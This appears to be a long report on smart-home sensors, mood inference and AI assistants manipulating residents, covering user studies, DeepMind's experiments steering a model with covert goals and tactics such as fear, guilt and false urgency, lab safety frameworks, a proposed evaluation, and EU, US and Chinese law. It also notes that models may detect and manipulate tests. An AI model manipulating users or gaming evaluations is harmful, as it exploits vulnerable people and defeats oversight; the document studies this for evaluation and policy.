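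The team then worked for three months with an 81-year-old woman who lives alone with her dog, and her son, who lives 20 minutes away. Her apartment had 33 sensors, and she wore a smartwatch. Each morning GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a summary report. She had about an hour to delete sentences or stop the whole report before it went to her son, and if she did nothing, he received it. She opened the report on 96 per cent of the days it arrived, and he did on 90 per cent. He mainly wanted to know that she was up and hadn't fallen. Both asked to keep receiving the reports when the study ended.

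The summaries could mislead even when every statement in them was true. One described the mother as "mostly sedentary", with some light activity in the kitchen. She agreed with each fact but complained that the report made it look as if "I do absolutely nothing". She had walked the dog and been out, but nearly all the sensors were indoors, several of them in the kitchen. When she was ill, a summary described her as restful. After the team gave the model more information about her routine, it reported an afternoon nap on a day she had been at the doctor's.

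She didn't know how her son would interpret what he read about her day. She deleted ten sentences on three days. One was about a jump in her heart rate, which she didn't want him to worry about, but he wasn't worried and would have liked more detail.

Li and colleagues chose this pair partly because they got on well and the mother needed little care. In a less friendly family, a son who wanted his mother to move into a home could quote "mostly sedentary" as evidence that she wasn't coping. A study of one pair can't show how often that happens. The study also didn't test mood inference, because the team dropped the section on emotion when the mother chose not to have a voice assistant. If she had accepted one, the report to her son might have described her mood, and she would have found an error about her mood harder to disprove than an error about a nap.

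There is much less research on landlords. In a 2012 study, a tenant hoped to use electricity data to persuade her landlord to replace inefficient appliances. A landlord who could read the same data might learn when she was at home.

### What residents and visitors accept

In *Investigating Receptiveness to Sensing and Inference in the Home Using Sensor Proxies*, Choe, Consolvo and colleagues showed 11 couples near Seattle what video, sound, electricity and movement data could reveal. The couples then spent four weeks with motion-activated lights, which recorded nothing but reminded them to imagine living with sensors.

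The 22 participants cared more about why a sensor was used than about the sensor itself. All of them would accept a camera in the bedroom if a doctor needed to investigate a sleep problem, but many disliked recordings that only helped to automate the home. One woman who strongly opposed sensors changed her mind when she remembered her late father's fall, because a sensor could have alerted the family. Some participants who objected to giving a company their electricity data became more willing when the researchers mentioned a discount.

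Some participants were surprised by what electricity data could reveal. One man found it "alarming and surprising" that the electric company could tell when he turned on the dishwasher. The researchers explained that such data might also reveal which programme someone was watching. Many participants thought this was fine if the data stayed in the home, but one husband pointed out that his wife could then learn that he watched pornography. Others imagined a divorce in which one partner used selected recordings against the other.

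Visitors and children had less say. Most participants would tell close friends and relatives about a recording system, but one father said he wouldn't tell an unfamiliar babysitter because he wanted to see what she would do. Several felt less need to tell anyone if the system kept only blurred video or garbled sound. Some who wouldn't warn their own visitors still expected a warning in other people's homes. Parents generally expected to decide whether to record. A seven-year-old told his father that he didn't want a recording because he might say something personal.

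People's first answers do not reliably predict what they will accept later. One mother in Choe's study wanted to film her son's behaviour for his therapist, but four weeks later she had decided against constant recording. The woman in Li's study was happy to share everything until she saw how the summaries described her. Acceptance can also grow, as it did among the Koreans who became more comfortable with sleep tracking after seeing their own data.

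In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 users of home assistants in China and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when it passed from the provider to another company. Promises to anonymise the data gave people little reassurance because they doubted that companies would do so.

Users also considered communications more sensitive than operational data. That makes sense if they are thinking about what the data contains rather than what a company could infer from it. Neither survey measured how many people would think of such inferences unprompted, since Choe's team explained them first and Zhang's asked about the risks of sharing data. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues review suggest that many people lack even basic facts. For example, many voice assistant users didn't know that the company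 kept their recordings permanently or that they could review them.

Respondents in the Chinese survey treated the home as safer than the world outside it, which may be a mistake for someone who lives with a partner like Tom.

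## Testing an assistant for manipulation before release

Testing how an assistant behaves can reveal whether the assistant itself manipulates people. It would not have revealed that Tom could control Anna with a door log and a camera that worked as their makers intended. The fullest published test of this kind is probably the Google DeepMind study, in which Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

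### The Google DeepMind experiments

In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as letting the British police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their view again.

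The researchers divided participants at random into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups typed messages to the model for at least five exchanges. For one of them, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, a setup called explicit steering. For the other, they gave the model the covert goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third group turned over static cards instead of using an AI, and the cards also favoured one side.

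Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up or staking some of the bonus they had earned. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups and funds were fictional.

The table uses odds ratios to compare each AI group with the group that read the cards. Odds are the share of people who did something divided by the share who didn't. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the model's goal, 65 per cent switched after explicit steering and 35 per cent after reading the cards. The odds of switching were 1.87 and 0.54, so the odds ratio is about 3.4. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

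| Outcome | Policy, explicit steering | Policy, goal only | Finance, explicit steering | Finance, goal only | Health, explicit steering | Health, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10* | 1.83* | 3.44* | 3.05* | 1.42* | 0.79 |
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46* | 1.39* | 4.76* | 3.53* | 1.04 | 0.73* |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 1.34* | 1.25* | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
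| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.38* | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The model changed opinions more easily than it changed what people did with their money. It clearly affected both only in finance. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than those in other countries to strengthen their views but more likely to act on them. A developer who had tested only on Americans could therefore have misjudged the effect in India.

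### Why counting tactics is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed (efficacy). They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises, blaming an out-group, and making people doubt their own perception or the information around them. A second language model searched the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent when the model had only a covert goal.

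Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as the covert goal alone, but it changed minds about equally often. Among people who had started on the other side, about 49 per cent switched under explicit steering, 46 per cent with the covert goal alone and 31 per cent after the cards. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with explicit steering switching anywhere from 3 percentage points fewer people to 9 points more, so the extra tactics may have helped a little.

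Counting an assistant's tactics doesn't measure their effect, partly because some tactics seem to backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while blaming an out-group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. An assistant can also change people's views by presenting facts selectively, without using any of the eight tactics. If a developer trained an assistant until the count fell to zero, it might persuade people just as well.

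The count also depends on the accuracy of the model that makes it. The model agreed with experts on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57.3 per cent of a set made up mostly of borderline cases. When experts labelled a few of these cases, their agreement with the model scored 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People evidently disagree about when a fair warning becomes an appeal to fear.

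Counting manipulative replies is still worthwhile, because a manipulative reply does process harm even when the person ignores it. But to find out whether an assistant changes people's behavior, a developer has to measure that behavior.

Health was the exception to the pattern in policy. In health, explicit steering persuaded 55 per cent of opponents to switch, against 41 per cent for the covert goal alone and 46 per cent for the cards. People who already leaned the model's way were less likely to strengthen their view after talking to a model with only the covert goal than after reading the cards. Instructions to manipulate therefore made a clear difference in health, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't count tactics there, so they can't say which mattered.

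They suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made it dull to talk to. Participants in the covert-goal group rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 in health, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users. More persuasive cards make the model look weaker by comparison, so the ratios for different subjects aren't strictly comparable.

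In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments differed greatly from the use of a home assistant, since the model had no voice, sensor data or profile of the participant, and they did not cover companionship or mental health. King writes that the team plans to study audio, video and images next. The team has also released the materials for running the experiments, which makers of other assistants could use as a starting point.

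### Benchmarks and simulated users

Experiments on thousands of people are slow, and developers update their models often. For every new version, developers can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method. Akbulut and colleagues review several benchmarks. *DarkBench* (2025) checks for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, and *PersuSafety* (2025) checks whether a model refuses to carry out unethical persuasion. Such a test could catch an assistant that had started to answer "good night" by promising to tell the user one more thing.

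A benchmark made of fixed prompts measures only how often an assistant tries to manipulate, not whether it succeeds, because there is no user to persuade. A language model playing a user can hold a conversation with the assistant and say it was persuaded. This is evidence of how language models imitate people, but it doesn't establish whether people would react the same way.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy test with simulated users, whom they instructed to show different levels of knowledge and resistance. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent with only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, though the order was the same. The simulation is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant than to predicting how often customers will encounter manipulation.

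The simulation also included a condition that the human experiments lacked, in which the researchers asked the model just to help the user decide. The model used manipulative tactics in 1.9 per cent of those replies. When the researchers gave it a side to argue for, the rate rose more than tenfold, even when they also told it not to deceive. A retailer who tells an assistant to promote a subscription may cause a similar increase without intending any manipulation.

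### How the leading laboratories treat manipulation

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then release the model only after an internal body had reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not publish a score that defines it.

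When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards, since releasing another capable model would then add little danger. This reasoning makes some sense for propaganda, because a propagandist can choose any model, but less sense in Anna's kitchen, where the danger comes from the one assistant that has her sleep records.

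OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and calls the argument unpersuasive. An unnamed safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that it seemed reasonable to address malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is vaguer than that of chemical weapons and hard to test before release. The list may change again, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though for reasons related to cyberattacks.

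OpenAI also addresses manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI has a point about influence operations. Hundreds of accounts posting the same story leave a pattern, and a test of the model can't reveal who will misuse it. An assistant that sells people blankets on evenings when they are sad leaves no such pattern, because each offer looks ordinary on its own. A monitoring team would notice only if it compared these homes with similar ones where the assistant had no information about mood, and by then customers would already have bought the blankets.

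Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for manipulating users. Anthropic (2026) states that its separate compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and has tiers for judging what a model can do.

These frameworks are designed for disasters. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Losses from sales of a $60 blanket would reach $1 billion only after nearly 17 million purchases. A company could therefore follow its framework fully without checking how its assistant treats a lonely customer.

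### A household evaluation in four parts

A test for home assistants would have to connect the sensors to what people do. The test below is built from existing designs and would need a trial run before anyone relied on it.

| Part | What the tester compares | Existing design it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Estimates from the sensors and estimates from a simple rule | Mood studies in lived-in homes |
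| Unprompted use | The assistant's replies when only the resident's inferred state differs | Audits with matched accounts, and simulated homes |
| Effect | People whose assistant has a sensor-derived profile and people whose assistant doesn't | The Google DeepMind experiments |
| Follow-up | The same groups of people, week by week | The five-day chatbot experiment |

The tester should compare the detector's accuracy with that of a simple rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. The detector that flagged Anna's evenings is right 80 per cent of the time. Only 5 per cent of her evenings are low, so a program that always answered "not low" would be right 95 per cent of the time but would never find a low evening. A more useful rule would predict each person's usual mood for that day and hour. The tester should then check how many more low evenings the detector finds than this rule does,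 for the same number of false alarms, in homes and weeks that the developer didn't use for training.

A poor score on this part of the test doesn't rule out manipulation, because even poor detection of mental states can raise sales. But the score helps explain the results of the other parts.

One test checks whether an assistant uses signs of a person's mood without being prompted to. The tester gives the assistant an ordinary commercial goal, such as selling a music subscription, and never mentions mood. The tester then repeats the same request many times, changing only the sleep record, which shows eight hours in half the runs and four in the other half. For models that take in sound directly, recorded human voices, some cheerful and some weary, could replace the sleep record. The tester compares how often the assistant makes an offer, when it does so, and which tactics it uses.

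Simulated homes like MindHelper's are good enough for testing manipulation, because only the assistant's behaviour is being tested. Some differences in that behaviour would be harmless or kind, such as a shorter answer at one in the morning. Reviewers could judge the others by asking whether the resident would object if the assistant gave its reason aloud. The simulated home has to look real, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

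**Effect.** All volunteers get the same assistant, goal and harmless suggestions, but the assistant receives the profile built from the home's sensors for only half of the volunteers. The main outcome is how many people follow a suggestion. The Google DeepMind study's comparison with the cards could not separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation at all. Here both groups have conversations, so the profile is the only difference.

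A third group, whose assistants receive a profile from somebody else's home, would make the result easier to interpret. If these assistants did as well as those with the right profile, the benefit would come from sounding personal, not from accurate sensing.

**Follow-up.** In the five-day experiment, one group's early resistance to personalised advice weakened during the week, so a single session could miss an effect that appears later or catch one that soon wears off. A test of eight to twelve weeks would give the profile time to improve and let residents get used to the device or tire of it. Each week the tester would record which suggestions residents followed, what they bought and returned, and who else they asked for advice. Switching the profile off for the last two weeks would show whether its effect persists.

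The analysis has to include people who unplug the speaker partway through the trial. They may be the ones the assistant pressured most, so leaving them out could understate how much pressure it applied. The developer would also have to keep the software unchanged throughout the trial, then repeat at least the simulated part after each update. An assistant that learns from sales after release may come to behave differently from the version that passed.

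### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 30 per cent of people follow a suggestion from the assistant without a profile, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 35 per cent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Filling in the numbers gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 people per group. The Google DeepMind study had about 1,120 people per condition for each topic, so even that study was slightly too small to detect such a difference reliably.

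Shared homes require a larger sample. If Anna's assistant has a profile, Tom, who lives with her, hears its suggestions too, so the tester has to assign everyone in a household to the same group. Two people who live together also tend to behave alike, so the second adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per home and ρ is how closely their behaviour agrees, from 0 to 1. The values of ρ in the table are invented.

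| Trial | People per group |
|---|---|
| 30 to 35 per cent, everyone lives alone | 1,370 |
| The same, two people per home, ρ = 0.3 | 1,780 |
| The same, and a fifth of participants drop out | 2,230 |
| 30 to 32 per cent, everyone lives alone | 8,380 |
| 30 to 35 per cent, living alone, ten suggestions each, ρ = 0.2 | 380 |

In the last row, ρ is the agreement between one person's responses to different suggestions. Testing several suggestions on each person means recruiting far fewer people, provided that they don't get bored.

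The developer should state before the trial the largest rise it would accept in the share of people following a suggestion, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that the assistant is safe. With 1,370 people per group and 30 per cent following the suggestion in both, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run about 3.4 percentage points either side of zero. That rules out a rise of 5 points but not one of 3, which across a million users would mean 30,000 more people following each suggestion.

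### Testing on vulnerable people

The people most at risk, such as those who are depressed, bereaved or losing their memory, are the hardest to include in the trial. A trial without them may pass an assistant that harms only them. But taking part may also harm them, and someone in a crisis may not be able to judge what they are agreeing to.

Akbulut and colleagues limited participants' possible losses to a small bonus, and a review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, everyone watched a video that explained the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. This kind of debriefing works for a study about a fictional fund, but it might not undo the effects of weeks of advice from a familiar voice assistant. King writes that the team is still working out how to test ethically in situations where people are more susceptible, such as conversations about deeply held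 beliefs.

Simulated vulnerable users can replace real ones in the test of unprompted use. Researchers can give the model far more aggressive instructions in a simulation than they could justify with people, and an assistant that singles out the gullible characters fails the test before real people use it. Simulations can't replace people in the test of effect, for which there are only partial substitutes.

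Testers could offer vulnerable volunteers suggestions that are good for them, such as a short walk, with a doctor or relative able to stop the trial. That would measure how readily they comply, although someone who agrees to a walk might still refuse a loan. Testers could also study healthy adults over their ordinary good and bad nights of sleep, without disrupting anyone's sleep. But one short night is much milder than grief, so a small effect in tired people would be weak evidence about bereaved people. Former scam victims and people who care for someone with dementia could read transcripts and mark where they would have become worried. They would probably notice pressure that engineers miss, but their judgments wouldn't measure its effects.

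The trial also produces a list of the moods in which people agree most readily, which a seller could use to manipulate them. The company running the test might use it that way itself. To prevent this, an outside laboratory could keep the detailed results and tell the company only whether the assistant passed.

Consent is harder to obtain in a home than in a laboratory, because the sensors also record partners, children and visitors. Researchers would need to ask each adult in private. Tom might eagerly volunteer the whole household. If the weekly questionnaires went through his account, he could also read Anna's answers.

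## Laws that limit inference and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act includes rules about inferring emotions and manipulating people. It has applied in stages since February 2025. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will take full effect in 2028. The latest amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that recognises emotions.

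| Rule | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Annex III, point 1(c) | 2 December 2027 |

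### What counts as emotion recognition

Three of these five rules depend on the definition of an emotion recognition system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. The term means an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

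The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind the courts, list voice, gait, typing rhythm and heartbeat as sources of biometric data. Software that infers sadness from Anna's voice therefore falls under the definition, as would EQ-Radio, which measured heartbeats from radio reflections. Software that infers the same sadness from her written words doesn't, because the guidelines don't count text as biometric data.

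Under that distinction, a company might avoid the emotion rules entirely by converting speech to text and discarding the audio. The product would lose little accuracy, because audio language models rely mostly on the words. A regulator could reply that the text came from a voice recording, so the rules cover the whole process.

The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Act gives the example of a system that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A bedroom clock can therefore estimate that Anna is exhausted without falling under the emotion rules, even though exhaustion may make her easier to persuade. The definition does include intentions, so a kitchen camera that infers from Anna's movements that she is looking for candles might legally be an emotion recognition system.

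Refrigerator openings are harder to classify. The Commission's examples of behavioural biometrics mostly concern how a body moves, but a vibration sensor on a refrigerator door records only that someone opened it. Most of the sensors in the Korean home study probably fall outside the definition, though the sleep mat may fall within it.

The word "purpose" could also make the rule hard to apply. If a speech model responds to a flat voice without labelling an emotion, its developer could say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody built it to infer emotions. Companies can't avoid the rule just by renaming an emotion, however, because under the guidelines, detecting an "angry attitude" counts as detecting anger.

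### Mood read from a voice

A smart speaker that estimates Anna's mood from her tone of voice is not banned in itself in an ordinary home, but the company has to tell her about it. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets this duty as requiring notice to everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The notice can be text, speech or an icon. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

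The notice doesn't have to include the reason for recognising emotions. Anna could hear "this device recognises emotions" and never learn that the company does it because sad people spend more. To find out, she would have to read the separate information that data-protection law requires, which most people don't do. The Commission adds that giving notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

The deployer, meaning the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, has the duty to inform. A company that analyses moods for its own purposes is probably a deployer, and would need a way to tell visitors as well as residents. But the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so if Tom turns on a mood feature for his own use, this article doesn't require him to tell Anna.

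From December 2027, emotion recognition systems must also meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to tell its wearer how she feels. They class it as high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. Amazon's discontinued Halo wristband, which judged how positive its wearer sounded, would probably have been high-risk too. The draft doesn't generally class language-based companion chatbots as high-risk, but one that read emotions from voice or video calls could be. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

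Products already on sale in December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their makers change the design significantly. Voice assistants often get new software, so whether they stay exempt depends on which updates count as significant. The bans in Article 5 apply to all products, regardless of when they went on sale.

Regulators could examine these systems more closely than outside auditors have. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, which appears to include Google's Gemini speakers. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep the relevant data. It can also inspect premises, and a company that refuses to cooperate risks penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily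 turnover per day. An inspector with access to the model could check whether it responds differently to people who sound tired.

### Mood read from request logs

If the company uses only the content and timing of Anna's requests, the AI Act's emotion rules don't apply, and the main limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

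The GDPR gives extra protection to data about a list of sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. A company usually needs explicit consent to use such data for marketing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company can't defend a label like "probably depressed" on the grounds that such labels are often wrong.

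Mood isn't on the list. The label "probably depressed" describes Anna's health, but "a bit low tonight" may not, so a cautious company could train its system to produce only labels like the second. The company would still need a lawful reason for the inference, and would have to disclose its purpose and stop using her data for direct marketing if she objected. She could also ask for a copy of any label.

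The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when someone uses them to identify a person. Reading mood from an anonymous voice could therefore count as emotion recognition under the AI Act without involving data that the GDPR specially protects, unless the result concerned health.

The GDPR and the AI Act do little about Tom, because both exempt purely personal or household activity. When he reads Anna's question about divorce lawyers in the log, laws on stalking, harassment and domestic abuse might help her instead.

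### An advertisement timed to loneliness

A travel firm learns that Anna's father is lonely, and his television shows him an advertisement for an expensive cruise at three in the morning. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission states in its 2025 guidelines that loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone can experience it. The ban might apply because of his age, but only if the firm exploits something connected with it, such as declining memory. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the firm had found out that he was deep in debt and offered him a ruinous loan, since the guidelines include over-indebtedness even when it is temporary.

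The guidelines place loneliness under the other ban, which covers manipulation. That ban applies when a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if this effect wasn't the system's objective.

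In one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, which closely resembles the cruise case, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But the example only illustrates how manipulation differs from persuasion. To use the ban, a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

The guidelines don't set an amount. Whether harm meets the test depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. A cruise that used up most of a widower's savings might meet the test, but a fairly priced $60 blanket almost certainly wouldn't, however manipulative the timing. The guidelines also allow a music service to match songs to listeners' moods, as long as it doesn't give them too many depressing ones.

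One argument for the harm threshold is that almost all advertising tries to reach people when they are likely to buy, and a ban with no minimum harm would leave regulators to decide which of millions of offers went too far. But the threshold also lets through the type of manipulation a home assistant could most easily carry out, a long series of small sales, each too minor to complain about. A regulator could add up the harm from these sales, since the guidelines allow for scale and cumulative effects, but it would need evidence that only the company is likely to have.

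It also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. A company that never checks whether its offers cluster on residents' bad evenings can more easily say it didn't know, but a regulator can respond that the clustering was foreseeable.

According to the guidelines, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair a customer's judgement is a sign of aggressive selling. Recent bereavement could qualify, but an ordinary lonely evening may not. The trader must also be aware of the misfortune, which is hard to prove if a ranking system picked the moment to sell by itself. The Digital Services Act separately bans online platforms from showing advertisements targeted by profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data. This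 protects users a platform has marked as depressed, but perhaps not those it has marked as lonely.

### A home that is also a workplace

Suppose a nanny works in Anna and Tom's flat, and the speaker estimates the mood of anyone who talks near it. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, as any space where people do tasks that their employer assigns, so the flat seems to count as a workplace while she is there.

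It is less clear whether the ban binds Anna and Tom. The Commission treats a person's use of AI as professional if it regularly brings them economic benefit or belongs to a business, trade or occupation. Paying someone to look after your own child doesn't obviously meet either condition. The nanny's lawyer could argue that managing an employee is not a purely personal activity, even at home. If the parents' use does count as purely personal, they have no duties under the Act as users of the system.

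The manufacturer has duties either way, because the ban covers selling such a system as well as using it. A camera advertised as showing parents how their nanny feels would be illegal to sell in the EU. The ban is much harder to apply to a general mood feature for families. Under the guidelines, systems that watch other people and unavoidably pick up workers too, such as one that looks for aggression in a stadium and also films the security guards, can fall outside the ban. This applies only if the deployer protects the workers from any bad consequences, and a private flat may have no deployer to do so.

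A home-care agency that installed the same speaker to check on its carers would have a much weaker case, since it is clearly acting as a business. It couldn't use the exception for medical and safety reasons by saying it was monitoring for burnout, because the guidelines specifically exclude that. The emotion rules don't cover ordinary video, so they wouldn't apply to the employer in the British interview study who slapped a domestic worker after merely seeing her use a phone.

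### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer regulator, relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and on a law that protects children's data online.

In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked. According to the complaint, Amazon sometimes kept the transcript even when it deleted the recording. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

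In the same year, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee had allegedly viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the algorithms it had developed from unlawfully reviewed videos. Losing a model may harm a large company more than a fine of this size, and the same remedy could apply to a mood detector built on improperly obtained recordings. But neither case concerned what the companies had inferred about anyone.

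Television makers have faced similar claims. Vizio paid $2.2 million in 2017 to settle allegations by the FTC and New Jersey that it had tracked what people watched on 11 million sets without their consent. In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over automatic content recognition. These cases depend mainly on whether viewers knew about the tracking and agreed to it, so a maker can reduce its legal risk with a clearer consent screen and keep collecting the data.

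Some states regulate inferences more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by algorithm, so it could cover a guess that Anna is depressed based on her music requests. California counts inferences about a person's psychological tendencies as personal information, so customers can ask to see them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue. This protects people from being identified by voice or face, but it might not cover a system that analyzes tone of voice without identifying the speaker, which might not need a voiceprint.

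### Rules that require a system to notice distress

The EU discourages machines from reading emotions, but New York requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to refer that person to a crisis service. California has had a similar law in force since January 2026. It exempts simple voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. An assistant that remembers bad news a user shared last week may therefore not qualify.

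China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, go considerably further. Under the draft, providers should assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction. If a user talks about suicide, a human must take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also bans emotional manipulation and requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

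The argument for such duties is that people tell assistants things they tell nobody else, often when they are alone, and a company that profits from those conversations shouldn't be free to ignore a plea for help. Users may also not notice their own dependence, though it is plain in the interaction log.

The main objection is that a system must monitor everyone to find the few who need help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of these users and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 120 people at risk and about 1,000 who are not, so about eight flags in nine would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if the system responds by showing a helpline number, but not if it sends the police. The Commission's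 draft guidelines also warn that emotion recognition is unreliable and generalises poorly, problems that a legal duty to use it would not fix.

The American laws concern what users express, so they conflict less with the European approach than they first appear to. An assistant can respond to "I don't want to be here any more" without analysing anyone's voice, and the EU's definition of emotion recognition doesn't cover this. China's draft is harder to reconcile with the European approach, because estimating emotion and dependence means watching people who haven't said that anything is wrong.

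A law could permit detection but restrict what companies may do with the result. The AI Act already has two models for this. It allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, and the guidelines forbid any other use of the data. For instance, an employer may monitor stress in someone operating a dangerous machine, but may not use the readings to judge performance. The amended Act also lets companies process sensitive data to correct bias in their systems if they limit reuse, keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards. A rule for homes could similarly let an assistant estimate distress to offer help, but bar companies from using the estimate for advertising, pricing or sales.

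Such a rule should probably let a company use signs of distress to withhold an offer. Otherwise, an assistant that detected sobbing would have to keep promoting a betting site.

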